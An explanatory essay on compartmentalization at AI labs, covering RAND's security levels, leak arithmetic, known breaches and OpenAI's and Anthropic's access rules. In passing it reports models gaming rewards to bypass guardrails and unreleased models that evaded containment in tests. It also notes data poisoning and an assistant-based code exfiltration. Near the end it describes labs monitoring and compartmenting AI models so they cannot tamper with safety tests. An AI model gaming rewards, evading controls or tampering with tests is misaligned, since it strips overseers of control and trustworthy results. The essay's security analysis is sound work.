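# Compartmentalization inside AI labs and its effect on internal strategic debate

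## What is compartmentalization, and what can an AI lab keep from its own staff?

Compartmentalization means giving each person in an organisation access to only some of its sensitive information. Armies and intelligence services developed it to limit what any one captive, defector or spy could give away. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have since adopted it to protect their research from rivals and foreign governments. It also limits what their employees know when they argue about what the company should build, sell or hold back.

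In 2024 OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers, under the internal code name Strawberry. The people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had specific access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarises Financial Times reporting.

### How a compartment works

The *Glossary of Security Terms, Definitions, and Acronyms*, a US defence handbook from the Center for Development of Security Excellence, defines "compartmentation" as a formal system for restricting access to selected activities or information. Under this need-to-know rule, people learn about other parts of the organisation only what their own duties require, however senior or trusted they are.

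The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *need-to-know* leaves it to an authorized holder of information to decide whether someone's task requires it, and the person without the information has no say. An engineer whose task is to make training faster may care a great deal whether the company releases a dangerous model, but that concern does not make information about the release necessary for the task. Unless the holder counts judging the company's direction as part of the engineer's job, the rule denies the engineer access, even if no one intends to suppress an argument.

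Reading someone in means formally admitting them to the group that may know about a restricted project. The US government first briefs the newcomer on what is unusual about the programme and how to handle its material, a step it officially calls indoctrination. The newcomer signs a non-disclosure agreement and is added to an access roster. Some programmes also fix the number of places in advance. Members can use a code name to mention the project in a calendar entry or a budget without revealing what it is.

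AI companies have borrowed this approach. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company told people about a given training improvement only if they needed to know about it. He called this "the standard compartmentalization strategy" of the intelligence community. OpenAI reportedly calls its own practice information tenting, and its early compartments seem to have been crude. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The same person said OpenAI later told more people about the particular things they needed to know.

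### Five kinds of restricted information

An AI lab can restrict its staff's access to algorithmic insights, model weights, and results on what unreleased models can do, as well as information about commercial and government deals and leaders' plans. A thief would want different items from this list than a worried employee would.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. Amodei's example was the "compute multiplier", a change to a model's design that makes training more efficient, as if the lab had more computing power. If one such change doubles efficiency, a rival that learns of it can get as much from its existing chips as it would otherwise get from twice as many, without doing the research itself. These secrets can also be stolen very quickly. Amodei told Patel that some are "like a one line equation".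 The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, points out that insights exist in code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of them. Knowing the equation does little to help an employee judge whether the company should release the finished model.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server" in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Someone who steals that file avoids the whole cost of research and training. Employees can learn how the model behaves without a copy of the file, by using the model or reading test reports.

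Judging whether a model is safe to release depends on its test results. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe the debates inside both companies in November 2026. Unreleased models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People were arguing over whether to release future models to the public, reserve them for internal deployment (use inside the company that built them) or stop training new ones. Employees can contribute little to that argument if they have heard only that the new model is powerful, and much more if they know how it got around its controls, how often, and whether any fix worked. Someone who stole the report of those test results would still not have the model or the recipe.

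Anyone who wants to support or oppose a deal has to know its terms. Curi reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon in 2026. The terms that matter in such an agreement are what the military may do with the models and what the company gets in return. They wouldn't help a thief train a model, but a competing bidder would find them useful.

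Leaders' plans cover what executives intend to do next and what would make them change course. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. A public statement cannot settle that disagreement, because an employee would need to know which test result would trigger a delay, how long the delay would last and who would make the decision.

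OpenAI's Strawberry project suggests how these kinds of information can be shared separately. A source in Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* (2024) said that how the technology worked was "a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI". But an internal document seen by Reuters described a plan for Strawberry models to do research by browsing the web autonomously. It covered what the technology was meant to make possible but left out the method. In July 2024 OpenAI showed staff at an all-hands meeting a research project that it claimed had new human-like reasoning skills, although Reuters could not determine whether this was Strawberry. Someone who had seen the document and a demonstration could have argued sensibly about whether OpenAI should build an AI that acts unsupervised on the internet, and knowing the training method would have added little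 to that argument.

An employee who thinks a particular training method is too risky has to know, at least in outline, what the method is. Mills describes such a risk in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. More capable models get better at gaming the rewards, and may bypass safety guardrails if cheating scores higher. But technical information can also help competitors. If they hear that a model has reached some ability, they learn that the goal is attainable, and a description of what the model does may suggest how. One of the sources who spoke to Reuters gave rivals a place to start looking by comparing Strawberry to Self-Taught Reasoner, a method from Stanford in which a model repeatedly creates its own training data.

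The division is a rule of thumb. Thieves mostly want insights and weights, while employees judging strategy mostly need results, deal terms and plans. The exceptions are mostly training methods that are themselves a safety problem.

### Compartments, confidentiality agreements and executive discretion

Executives sometimes withhold information from staff for ordinary reasons, such as an unfinished negotiation or a decision the chief executive has not yet made. This is executive discretion rather than compartmentalization, because no access rule forbids telling the staff. An employee who learns of a company decision from the news may confuse the two. Confidentiality agreements are also different, because staff know the information but may not tell outsiders.

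These arrangements differ in whether a colleague who knows the answer to an employee's question may give it. If only a confidentiality agreement applies, the colleague can answer. If the subject belongs to a compartment, the colleague must refuse unless the company has given the employee access to that compartment. If the matter is still at executives' discretion, the few who know about it can choose whether to answer.

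Staff may be surprised by a decision because the company restricted access to the plan or because the chief executive made up their mind that morning, so surprise alone does not establish that information was compartmentalized. Looser access rules could address only the first cause, because in the second case there was no plan to share earlier.

Punishments for leaking are just as ambiguous. Curi reports that on 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. The allegation could mean passing material to an outsider, which would breach confidentiality, or to a colleague outside the project, which would breach a compartment. Firings like these may well make people more careful about speaking up, which harms debate in a different way from withholding facts from them.

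### Two charges and a defence

Strategic debate here means argument inside a company over what to build, how fast to build it, whom to deal with, and what to release or hold back. AI labs clearly have such debates. Curi describes researchers who repeatedly clashed with company strategy, and a petition on "pacing the frontier" that more than 1,000 AI company employees backed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

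None of this establishes that the dissent is informed, meaning that the dissenters know the facts behind the decision they dispute. Researchers can more easily make an informed objection to a political donation, because they can judge a political group by what it does in public. A critic of an unreleased model has to rely on the company's private tests, and may not have access to them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, described the worry in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo expected its existence to stay secret for some months. Only leadership, security and a few siloed teams would know what the latest systems could do. He guessed that three to nine months already passed between a frontier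 capability first existing and its public announcement.

This picture leads to two criticisms of compartmentalization. The first is that it loses dissent, because people who might have caught a mistake never see the evidence for it. In Kokotajlo's forecast, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the newest AI was trustworthy, without the expertise of the rest of the company. The second is that it concentrates judgment. A similarly small group of corporate leaders and government officials would read the reports, decide which concerns to take seriously and dismiss the others. Kokotajlo wrote that he was not confident in all this, and a forecast about AGI doesn't prove what labs do today, but both criticisms are clear enough to test.

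A company could brief every employee in full and still let its chief executive decide alone. Kokotajlo accepts something close to that in his essay for the AI Futures Project. He wants companies to publish what their systems can do, along with a safety case (a documented argument that a system is not endangering people), while keeping the weights away from terrorists. He concedes that the same tiny group would still make the decisions, though a wider range of people would join the discussion beforehand.

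The argument for compartmentalization is that secrets otherwise leak. Amodei told Patel that if everyone in a 1,000-person company knows every secret, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and a spy too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the AI security field, cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems. These are serious reasons, even for someone who thinks poorly of AI executives.

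But the engineer took custom hardware designs and software for training advanced AI, which count as algorithmic insight in the terms used above. The case justifies guarding insights and, by extension, weights, but guarding test results, deal terms or plans requires a further argument. One such argument is that news of a breakthrough makes rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to believe this but no longer does, because he thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects leaders to keep AGI secret partly because they fear a public backlash or being shut down. If he is right, some compartments will protect a company more from its critics than from thieves, and employees outside one will have trouble telling which kind it is.

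## How does restricting access protect secrets, and how well?

Compartments limit how many people can leak any one secret and how much any one person can leak. Dario Amodei told Patel in 2023 that a very small number of people at Anthropic could leak all of its compute multipliers, the company's term for training improvements, and a larger number could leak one. Anthropic had about 150 people at the time and had introduced these restrictions over the previous few months. His warning about a leaker and a spy concerned a 1,000-person company where everyone knows every secret, so he was preparing for a problem that would get worse as Anthropic grew.

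Leakers and spies require somewhat different defences. A leaker passes on what they already know, perhaps through carelessness or anger, so the damage depends on how much the company has told them. A spy seeks more information by asking to join other projects or coaxing colleagues into talking. A compartment works against a spy only if the people inside it notice those attempts and refuse.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic wanted an attack on the company to cost more than training a comparable model from scratch, and that it had not reached that point yet. If a state made stealing the model weights its top priority, he said, "They would succeed." On this view, compartments help by making theft more expensive, because a thief who wants everything has to break into several places or recruit several people.

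### The arithmetic of a leak

Nobody has published a leak rate for AI lab employees, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a given year, then n people all keep it with probability 0.998ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

Suppose each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 86% if 1,000 people know the secret (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰), and about 6% if 30 do.

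Now suppose the company has ten secrets and gives each to a separate group of 30 people. Then 300 people have something to leak, so even with quite strict compartments, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%.

But the two companies lose very different amounts if a leaker gives away everything they know. The open company has an 86% chance of losing all ten secrets, and loses more than eight a year on average. The divided company loses an average of about 0.6 of a secret a year. It would lose all ten only if every group had a separate leak, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion.

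The results depend heavily on the assumed leak rate. At 0.02% a year, a secret known to 1,000 people has an 18% chance of leaking in a year and one known to 30 has a 0.6% chance, so compartments remove nearly all of a moderate risk. At 2% a year, even a group of 30 has a 45% chance of a leak. The risk also grows over time. At the original rate, the group of 30 has about a 16% chance of a leak over three years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give a lab an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A group of 30 may be small enough to protect an innovation that rivals will soon find for themselves, but too large to protect one that will still matter in three years.

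The chance of losing everything is tiny only if leaks from different groups are independent, and in a real company they aren't. If all ten groups keep their notes on one system, and an intruder has a 5% chance of getting into it each year, the chance of losing all ten secrets at once is at least 5% a year, even if the staff is divided into smaller groups.

Leaders who know everything cause a similar problem. If ten executives each know all ten secrets and leak no more often than anyone else, they add a 2% chance each year that all ten secrets will leak. The true figure is probably higher, because a competent spy will target the people who know the most. A company decision that angers staff may also make many of them more willing to leak at the same time. If the access rules themselves cause the anger, the company loses some of the protection it hoped to gain from them.

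AI tools have added another shared weakness. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may suggest code to a user who has no permission to open the repository it came from, so giving separate research groups the same assistant could weaken the separation between them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that security practitioners at frontier AI companies were increasingly worried about this kind of leak. They also cite a 2025 demonstration called CamoLeak, which showed that an attacker could use GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant to extract source code and passwords from a victim's private repositories.

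### RAND's study of attacks and defences

In a RAND report published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central organizing principle for protecting algorithmic insights, because a lab can't confine them to a few servers as it can model weights.

Their evidence comes mainly from 20 experts consulted around a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten attended in person and ten took part remotely in their own time. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets rating which attacks were feasible for each kind of attacker and which defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where a proposed defence looked too weak or needlessly strong. They also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts, searched the literature for real cases, and took comments on a draft.

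This is a reasonable way to collect expert judgment on a subject with few public records, but it doesn't measure how often attacks happen or how often defences stop them. The panel also leaned heavily towards security. It included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence (spying that works through people), but only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. It was therefore better placed to judge how secrets escape than how strict rules would affect research.

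Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting at an insight. They took 38 from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights and added six that matter specifically because people can communicate ideas. The additions are:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of an employee in friendly conversation
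- getting them from former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later copies out sensitive information

The experts thought several of the 44 attacks were feasible even for an amateur, including using exposed passwords, finding a misconfigured system, tricking an employee, and learning secrets from a former employee. Compartments don't prevent most of these attacks, but they limit what the RAND team calls the "blast radius". A thief who steals one employee's password gets only the secrets that employee could access.

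The report matches five insight security levels to five classes of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at level 4 also does everything required at levels 1 to 3.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
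| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders appear at level 3, despite having far less money than a crime syndicate, because they already have access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more cautious about the top of the scale. They write that systems at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" thwart all or most of the attackers in question, but for level 5 they say only that someone could plausibly claim this.

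### What Dr. Chen can learn at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how compartments work in practice by following a single request through an imaginary company, FrontierOrg. Its Training Process team has developed a recipe that lets the company train a model to a given ability with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, on the Data Curation team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so that her team can decide what data to prioritise next.

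Suppose the company has almost no security rules. Dr. Chen asks a colleague on Slack, who pastes the complete recipe, with its settings and the analysis behind it, into a channel that dozens of employees can see. Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. She now has all the information, as does anyone who breaks into her laptop or any account with access to the channel, and the company cannot find out how many copies exist.

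At level 1, FrontierOrg encrypts and logs its messages and makes everyone sign in properly. But Dr. Chen, like any other employee, can open the Training Process team's repository and read the full recipe, so a thief still needs only one employee's login to steal it.

The company adopts need-to-know sharing at level 2, and Dr. Chen loses her access to the repository. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the Training Process team. The head decides that she doesn't need the recipe, so she gets a summary of how its efficiency varies with the data. Only managers' judgment and the company's habits enforce this, not software.

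Level 3 turns the habit into a formal system. The recipe now belongs to a compartment code-named ALPINE, and Dr. Chen's team works in one called SUMMIT. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement specific to their compartment. Someone cleared for ALPINE writes her a sanitized summary and sends it through a logged channel, where monitoring software raises an alert because no one has sent material from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An employee who collected summaries from many compartments would leave a conspicuous trail.

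At level 4, two authorized people in ALPINE must approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controlled every SUMMIT server still could not read ALPINE's files. Dr. Chen's copy of the summary carries a hidden marker unique to her, which would identify the copy as hers if it turned up at a competitor. Software also tracks any document she writes that draws on the summary and restricts where she can send it.

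By level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. The two teams work in separate, shielded buildings with no network between them. She sends her question through administrators who are allowed to see that a request exists but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare a summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point.

Dr. Chen's knowledge changes most between levels 1 and 2, when she goes from reading the full recipe to receiving someone else's summary. The summary barely changes at higher levels, but the added measures make theft much harder and slow her down when she needs an answer or wants to ask a follow-up question. Level 2 is the cheap part of the scheme, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers may already have its measures in place. Researchers can therefore lose sight of one another's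 work without their lab moving them into shielded buildings.

The summary serves Dr. Chen's task well, but it would give her little basis for questioning the recipe. Suppose the recipe saved computing power by using rewards that taught the model to cheat. A summary about data composition probably wouldn't include this, and she couldn't check it against the original. It would also be hard for her to claim that she needed to see more, since her job is to choose data. The RAND team includes whistleblower reporting and protection at level 2, but employees can't report a problem they don't know about.

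Where a company draws its boundaries also matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, as examples, separating existing capabilities from future research directions, and general techniques from those specific to potentially dangerous capabilities. Either might make sense as protection against theft, but an employee who wants to argue that the company is heading somewhere dangerous needs to know both what its models can do now and what it plans to build next.

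### What the stricter levels cost

The RAND panel's experts broadly agreed about levels 1 and 2, which amount to good security practice. They disagreed about measures that would slow down research, make collaboration harder or change a company's culture. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, most experts on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that these measures had serious drawbacks, but they differed over whether the protection justified the drawbacks for a particular organisation.

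Experts also disagreed about physical security, partly because of their professional backgrounds. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and electromagnetic shielding were necessary or worth the money. Most from the intelligence community considered such measures essential against a hostile state.

Some of the drawbacks are obvious. At level 4 the company restricts foreign travel, requires staff to report relationships and reviews their social media posts. At level 5 it forbids remote work on sensitive insights and may require people to live on site. Researchers subject to these rules could probably find a job at a competitor that doesn't have them.

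Another level 5 rule says that, for the most sensitive work, nobody may belong to more than one compartment at a time. Moving between compartments requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this rule particularly hard for AI research, where people often have to combine ideas from several areas. Dr. Chen's question is an example, because the best data depends on the training method and may also affect which method is best. She would not have needed to ask if one person had been in both compartments.

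The earlier arithmetic shows why a security officer would want the rule anyway. If the company lets each of its 300 researchers into two compartments instead of one, every secret has 60 holders instead of 30. Its annual chance of leaking rises from about 6% to about 11%, and each leaker can give away two secrets. For some projects, that would be worth the added risk if it let the people designing the training method understand the data. Weighing the risk against the benefit requires an estimate of how much research the rule prevents, and the RAND report doesn't include one.

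### Would compartments have stopped the known leaks?

No public data measure how many thefts compartments prevent. Spies who give up because they can't reach the files seldom make the news, and successful thefts may also go unreported. Amodei told Patel that there may be many attacks in which someone steals information and uses it silently. The known incidents are therefore a skewed sample, but we can still ask whether tighter internal access would have made a difference in each.

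Compartments would probably have helped most in the breach of OpenAI in early 2023. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which carries New York Times reporting.

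This is close to Dr. Chen's open Slack channel. If the researchers had discussed each project in a space open only to its members, one stolen account would have exposed much less. How much less depends on how the hacker got in, which the reporting doesn't cover. Someone who controlled the messaging system could have read every space on it, unless the company had encrypted each with a different key, as at level 4. OpenAI has since tightened internal access considerably, notably in 2025.

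But the forum was presumably also where employees learned what colleagues on other projects were doing. The breach led to an argument inside OpenAI about whether the company took security seriously, which was possible because executives had told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI. According to The Star, the executives thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked on the safety of future systems at OpenAI, afterwards sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other foreign adversaries.

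Linwei Ding's theft from Google, often cited by advocates of tighter AI security, is harder to judge. Ding joined Google as an engineer in 2019 and wrote software for its supercomputing data centres. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material into a personal cloud account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the material detailed Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was founding a company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

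A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, but Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is now better evidence of an employee stealing for his own business than of a foreign government running a spy inside an AI lab.

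Google had given Ding access, for his job, to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform, and the AI models that ran on them, according to an earlier announcement by the U.S. Department of Justice. Finer compartments could have reduced what he took, since someone who writes software for a data centre perhaps does not need the design details of every chip and network card. But that person does need to know a good deal about the chips that will run the software, so even a strict need-to-know rule would have left Ding with plenty to steal.

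Other defences might have caught him sooner. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 indictment lists guards, cameras at most entrances and badge checks among Google's protections, but these do little to stop an employee copying files at his own desk. Google discovered the uploads of 2022 and 2023 only after someone tipped off its security staff in late December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload. The theft went unnoticed for that long even though the judge described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. After the tip, investigators found that his work laptop's activity logs had already recorded the uploads, according to The Wire China. Software that blocks or flags large transfers to personal accounts, which the RAND team recommends from level 3, could have stopped the copying whatever his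 access rights were.

Most people who take secrets out of a lab do so by changing jobs rather than by copying files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees carry insights in their heads and may not realise that a technique they use every day is proprietary. The odds are much worse here than for deliberate leaks. If one person in ten leaves each year, to take another invented figure, a group of 30 people who know a secret has about a 96% chance of losing at least one member in a year.

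Compartments can't prevent this, but they do limit what each person takes along. A researcher who leaves the divided company knows one secret, rather than the ten they would have known at the open company. Compartments may also clarify what a leaver must keep secret, because a non-disclosure agreement that names a specific compartment is harder to misunderstand than one covering everything confidential. Even so, a rival can still get the one technique it lacks by hiring an expert on it.

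Anthropic lost information in March 2026 through two mistakes, with no thief or disloyal employee involved. The system that stored material for its website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The files included details of an unreleased model that Anthropic described as the most capable it had trained, and of a private retreat for European chief executives. Anthropic blamed "human error" in the system's configuration.

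Dividing secrets among researchers would hardly have helped, because someone had already put this information into drafts for the public website. A rule that kept sensitive drafts off that system until publication day might have helped, as might labels that stop software from uploading restricted files. Mistakes like this are common. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that more than 11% of reported US data breaches involved an organisation accidentally disclosing its own data.

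A few days later Anthropic accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the company had apparently uploaded the original code to a public software platform when it meant to upload only the finished product. The code didn't include the weights of any Claude model, but it revealed how the tool directs the model and connects it to other software, which a competitor could imitate.

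Here too the failure was at the boundary between the company and the public, and limiting which employees could read the code would not have prevented it. Separation does help to contain such accidents, since a package can expose only what someone puts in it, and nobody had any reason to put model weights in this one. But the separation was incomplete, because Anthropic had let a restricted project's code name into the files of a product it ships to the public. A security researcher who examined the leaked code told Nolan that it contained further evidence of an unreleased model with the internal name Capybara, and inferred that the company might release a fast and a slow version.

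Compartments offer no protection against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Distillation requires no information from the rival's employees. Anyone with an account can ask the rival's model a great many questions and use the answers as training data.

How much a rival can learn this way is uncertain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss a related attack, model extraction, in which someone works out a model's internal numbers from its answers. Researchers have recovered one component of OpenAI models with only ordinary customer access, but experts disagreed widely about how plausible the attack was in general. The RAND team also attributes the Chinese company DeepSeek's success partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models. That alone doesn't show that DeepSeek copied a competitor, because companies also distil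 their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

The defences that do apply concern what the product reveals to its users. A lab can limit how much technical information its public interface returns, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend from level 2. But it can't hide an idea that is obvious from using the product. They give the concept of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Despite the secrecy around Strawberry inside OpenAI, anyone who used the released o1 could see that it reasoned before it answered.

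## Which access rules have the leading labs adopted?

Outsiders know most about the access rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Unnamed insiders told reporters what it was like to work under OpenAI's rules, while Anthropic published its own plans, which describe what the company meant to do. This difference in evidence makes it hard to say which company is stricter, because employees notice how a rule makes their work harder, while a company writing about its own rule tends to stress the purpose.

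### OpenAI's tents and locks

The main account of OpenAI's rules is a July 2025 Financial Times article, which cites several people close to the company. OODA Loop's summary of the article, *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, says OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* dates the start to the summer of 2024.

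The information tents restricted code and data as well as conversation, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on some office areas, kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers and vetted staff more closely. Its internal systems blocked internet access by default, and each connection needed explicit approval. That rule was meant to stop leaks of model weights, according to The Decoder.

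Of these measures, the tents do the most to limit what colleagues know about one another's work. A researcher who scans a finger to enter a lab and works there on an offline machine can still learn everything about the project, though the machine makes it harder to carry the information out. On their own, the scanners, offline computers and internet rule would have made it harder for OpenAI staff to copy files, but would have had little effect on their ability to argue about the company's direction.

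Accounts of the rule for Strawberry differ slightly. The Decoder says it covered any discussion with uncleared colleagues, while McKay says only cleared employees could discuss the project in communal parts of the office. McKay's version would be milder, since two employees could still discuss the project in a meeting room, but it would end the casual talk through which people often hear about projects outside their own.

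All-or-nothing access, which one insider complained about, can hinder safety work. A safety researcher may need to see how an unreleased model behaved in tests, but not the recipe used to train it. Under an all-or-nothing rule, OpenAI must either show the researcher both or withhold both, and a cautious manager will withhold both. Finer compartments can leave staff better informed, because the company can share the test results with more people without showing any more of them the training recipe, its most valuable secret.

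OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction. The same insider said the company later eased the rule, though this is one person's impression, and access still depended on what people needed for their work.

OpenAI denied that any specific incident had prompted the changes. A spokesperson told the Financial Times it was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs", according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. That statement doesn't address the tents, so the details still depend on the insiders' accounts. Those accounts are plausible, partly because Reuters had separately heard about the secrecy around Strawberry a year earlier.

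### OpenAI's leak-tracing tool

In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was using a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool lists files and channels that contain the published information, along with the people who had access to them.

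Compartments should make this kind of search much more effective. An article might contain three leaked facts, one from a channel with 30 members, one from an email to 40 people and one from a document open to 25. Each list alone is too long to be much use, but perhaps only two people are on all three. If all 1,000 employees could read everything, the same search would return all of their names.

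Those two people might both be innocent. The leaker could have heard one of the facts over lunch, which leaves no record, or two people could each have given the reporter part of the story. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with the tool, but it could still change how people behave. Someone who opens a document out of curiosity or concern about a project adds their name to a list that security staff may later search, so the safest habit is to read only what the job requires, even where the company allows more.

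The tool also has to search across many of OpenAI's own compartments to work, so anyone who gained control of it could look for secrets as easily as for leakers. The RAND study found that security practitioners worry about this weakness in ordinary coding assistants, and a program that can read staff email is a considerably more valuable target.

### Anthropic's clearance levels

Anthropic was already limiting who knew about its training improvements by 2023, as Amodei told Patel. In October 2024, it outlined a fuller scheme, which appears on its page of updates to the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI (Anthropic, 2026). The outline describes safeguards for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protection that the policy then required for models with certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding but said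 many of the security measures were already in place.

Under this plan, each employee has a clearance level, the company classifies its data by sensitivity, and each role has its own detailed permissions. Anthropic names training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings engineers choose before training a model) as information these permissions should protect. It would also divide its assets into compartments by type, so that an intruder or a disloyal employee could reach only some of them.

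The plan doesn't give the number of clearance levels or the share of staff at each one. Anthropic calls employees with ordinary access "regular-clearance staff", which implies that others can see more. If 90% of researchers had a higher clearance, the system would barely affect internal debate, but if 5% did, most researchers would depend on summaries from a small group.

Model weights have stricter rules. Anthropic wanted to end standing access to them, so that even a senior engineer would have to request access each time. The engineer gives a reason, confirms the request on a physical security device and gets another employee's approval. Access is then temporary, with as few permissions as possible. Researchers do most of their work through tools that never give them the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights on its systems and watch for anyone who accessed them.

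These rules hardly restrict internal debate, since staff can judge a model's behaviour without having access to its weights. Limits on who can see training techniques restrict it more, because the safety concern is sometimes about the technique itself.

Anthropic doesn't claim that its ASL-3 security would stop every disloyal employee. In May 2025 it changed a footnote in the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must protect against. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The compartments may still limit what the excluded insiders can take.

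Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, recommends much stronger controls for every frontier developer once AI can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or has dramatically sped up AI progress. Each developer should then have an internal usage policy for its models and use strong compartments, controls or monitoring to stop insiders from getting round it. This should apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

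A rule that binds the chief executive is a partial remedy for concentrated power. It limits what the chief executive can do with a model, such as secretly altering it or using it to cause a catastrophe, but it wouldn't require the chief executive to tell staff about a planned release or give them any say in it.

Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development. AI systems would search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI models, and training that departs from Anthropic's constitution, the published document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. OpenAI's reported tool traces a leak back to an employee, while Anthropic's logs could also expose a team that was training a model for a hidden purpose, even on an executive's orders. Whether they would depends on who can read the logs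 and who can switch them off.

The policy also recommends compartments as a defence against AI models. A company that uses AI to write its code and run its experiments gives that AI many chances to interfere with later models. Anthropic suggests restricting what each model can access, for much the same reason that a company restricts its engineers' access. This need not withhold information from any human, and it's a rare case in which stricter compartments could give employees more trustworthy information, because they have better reason to believe safety test results if a model can't tamper with the tests.

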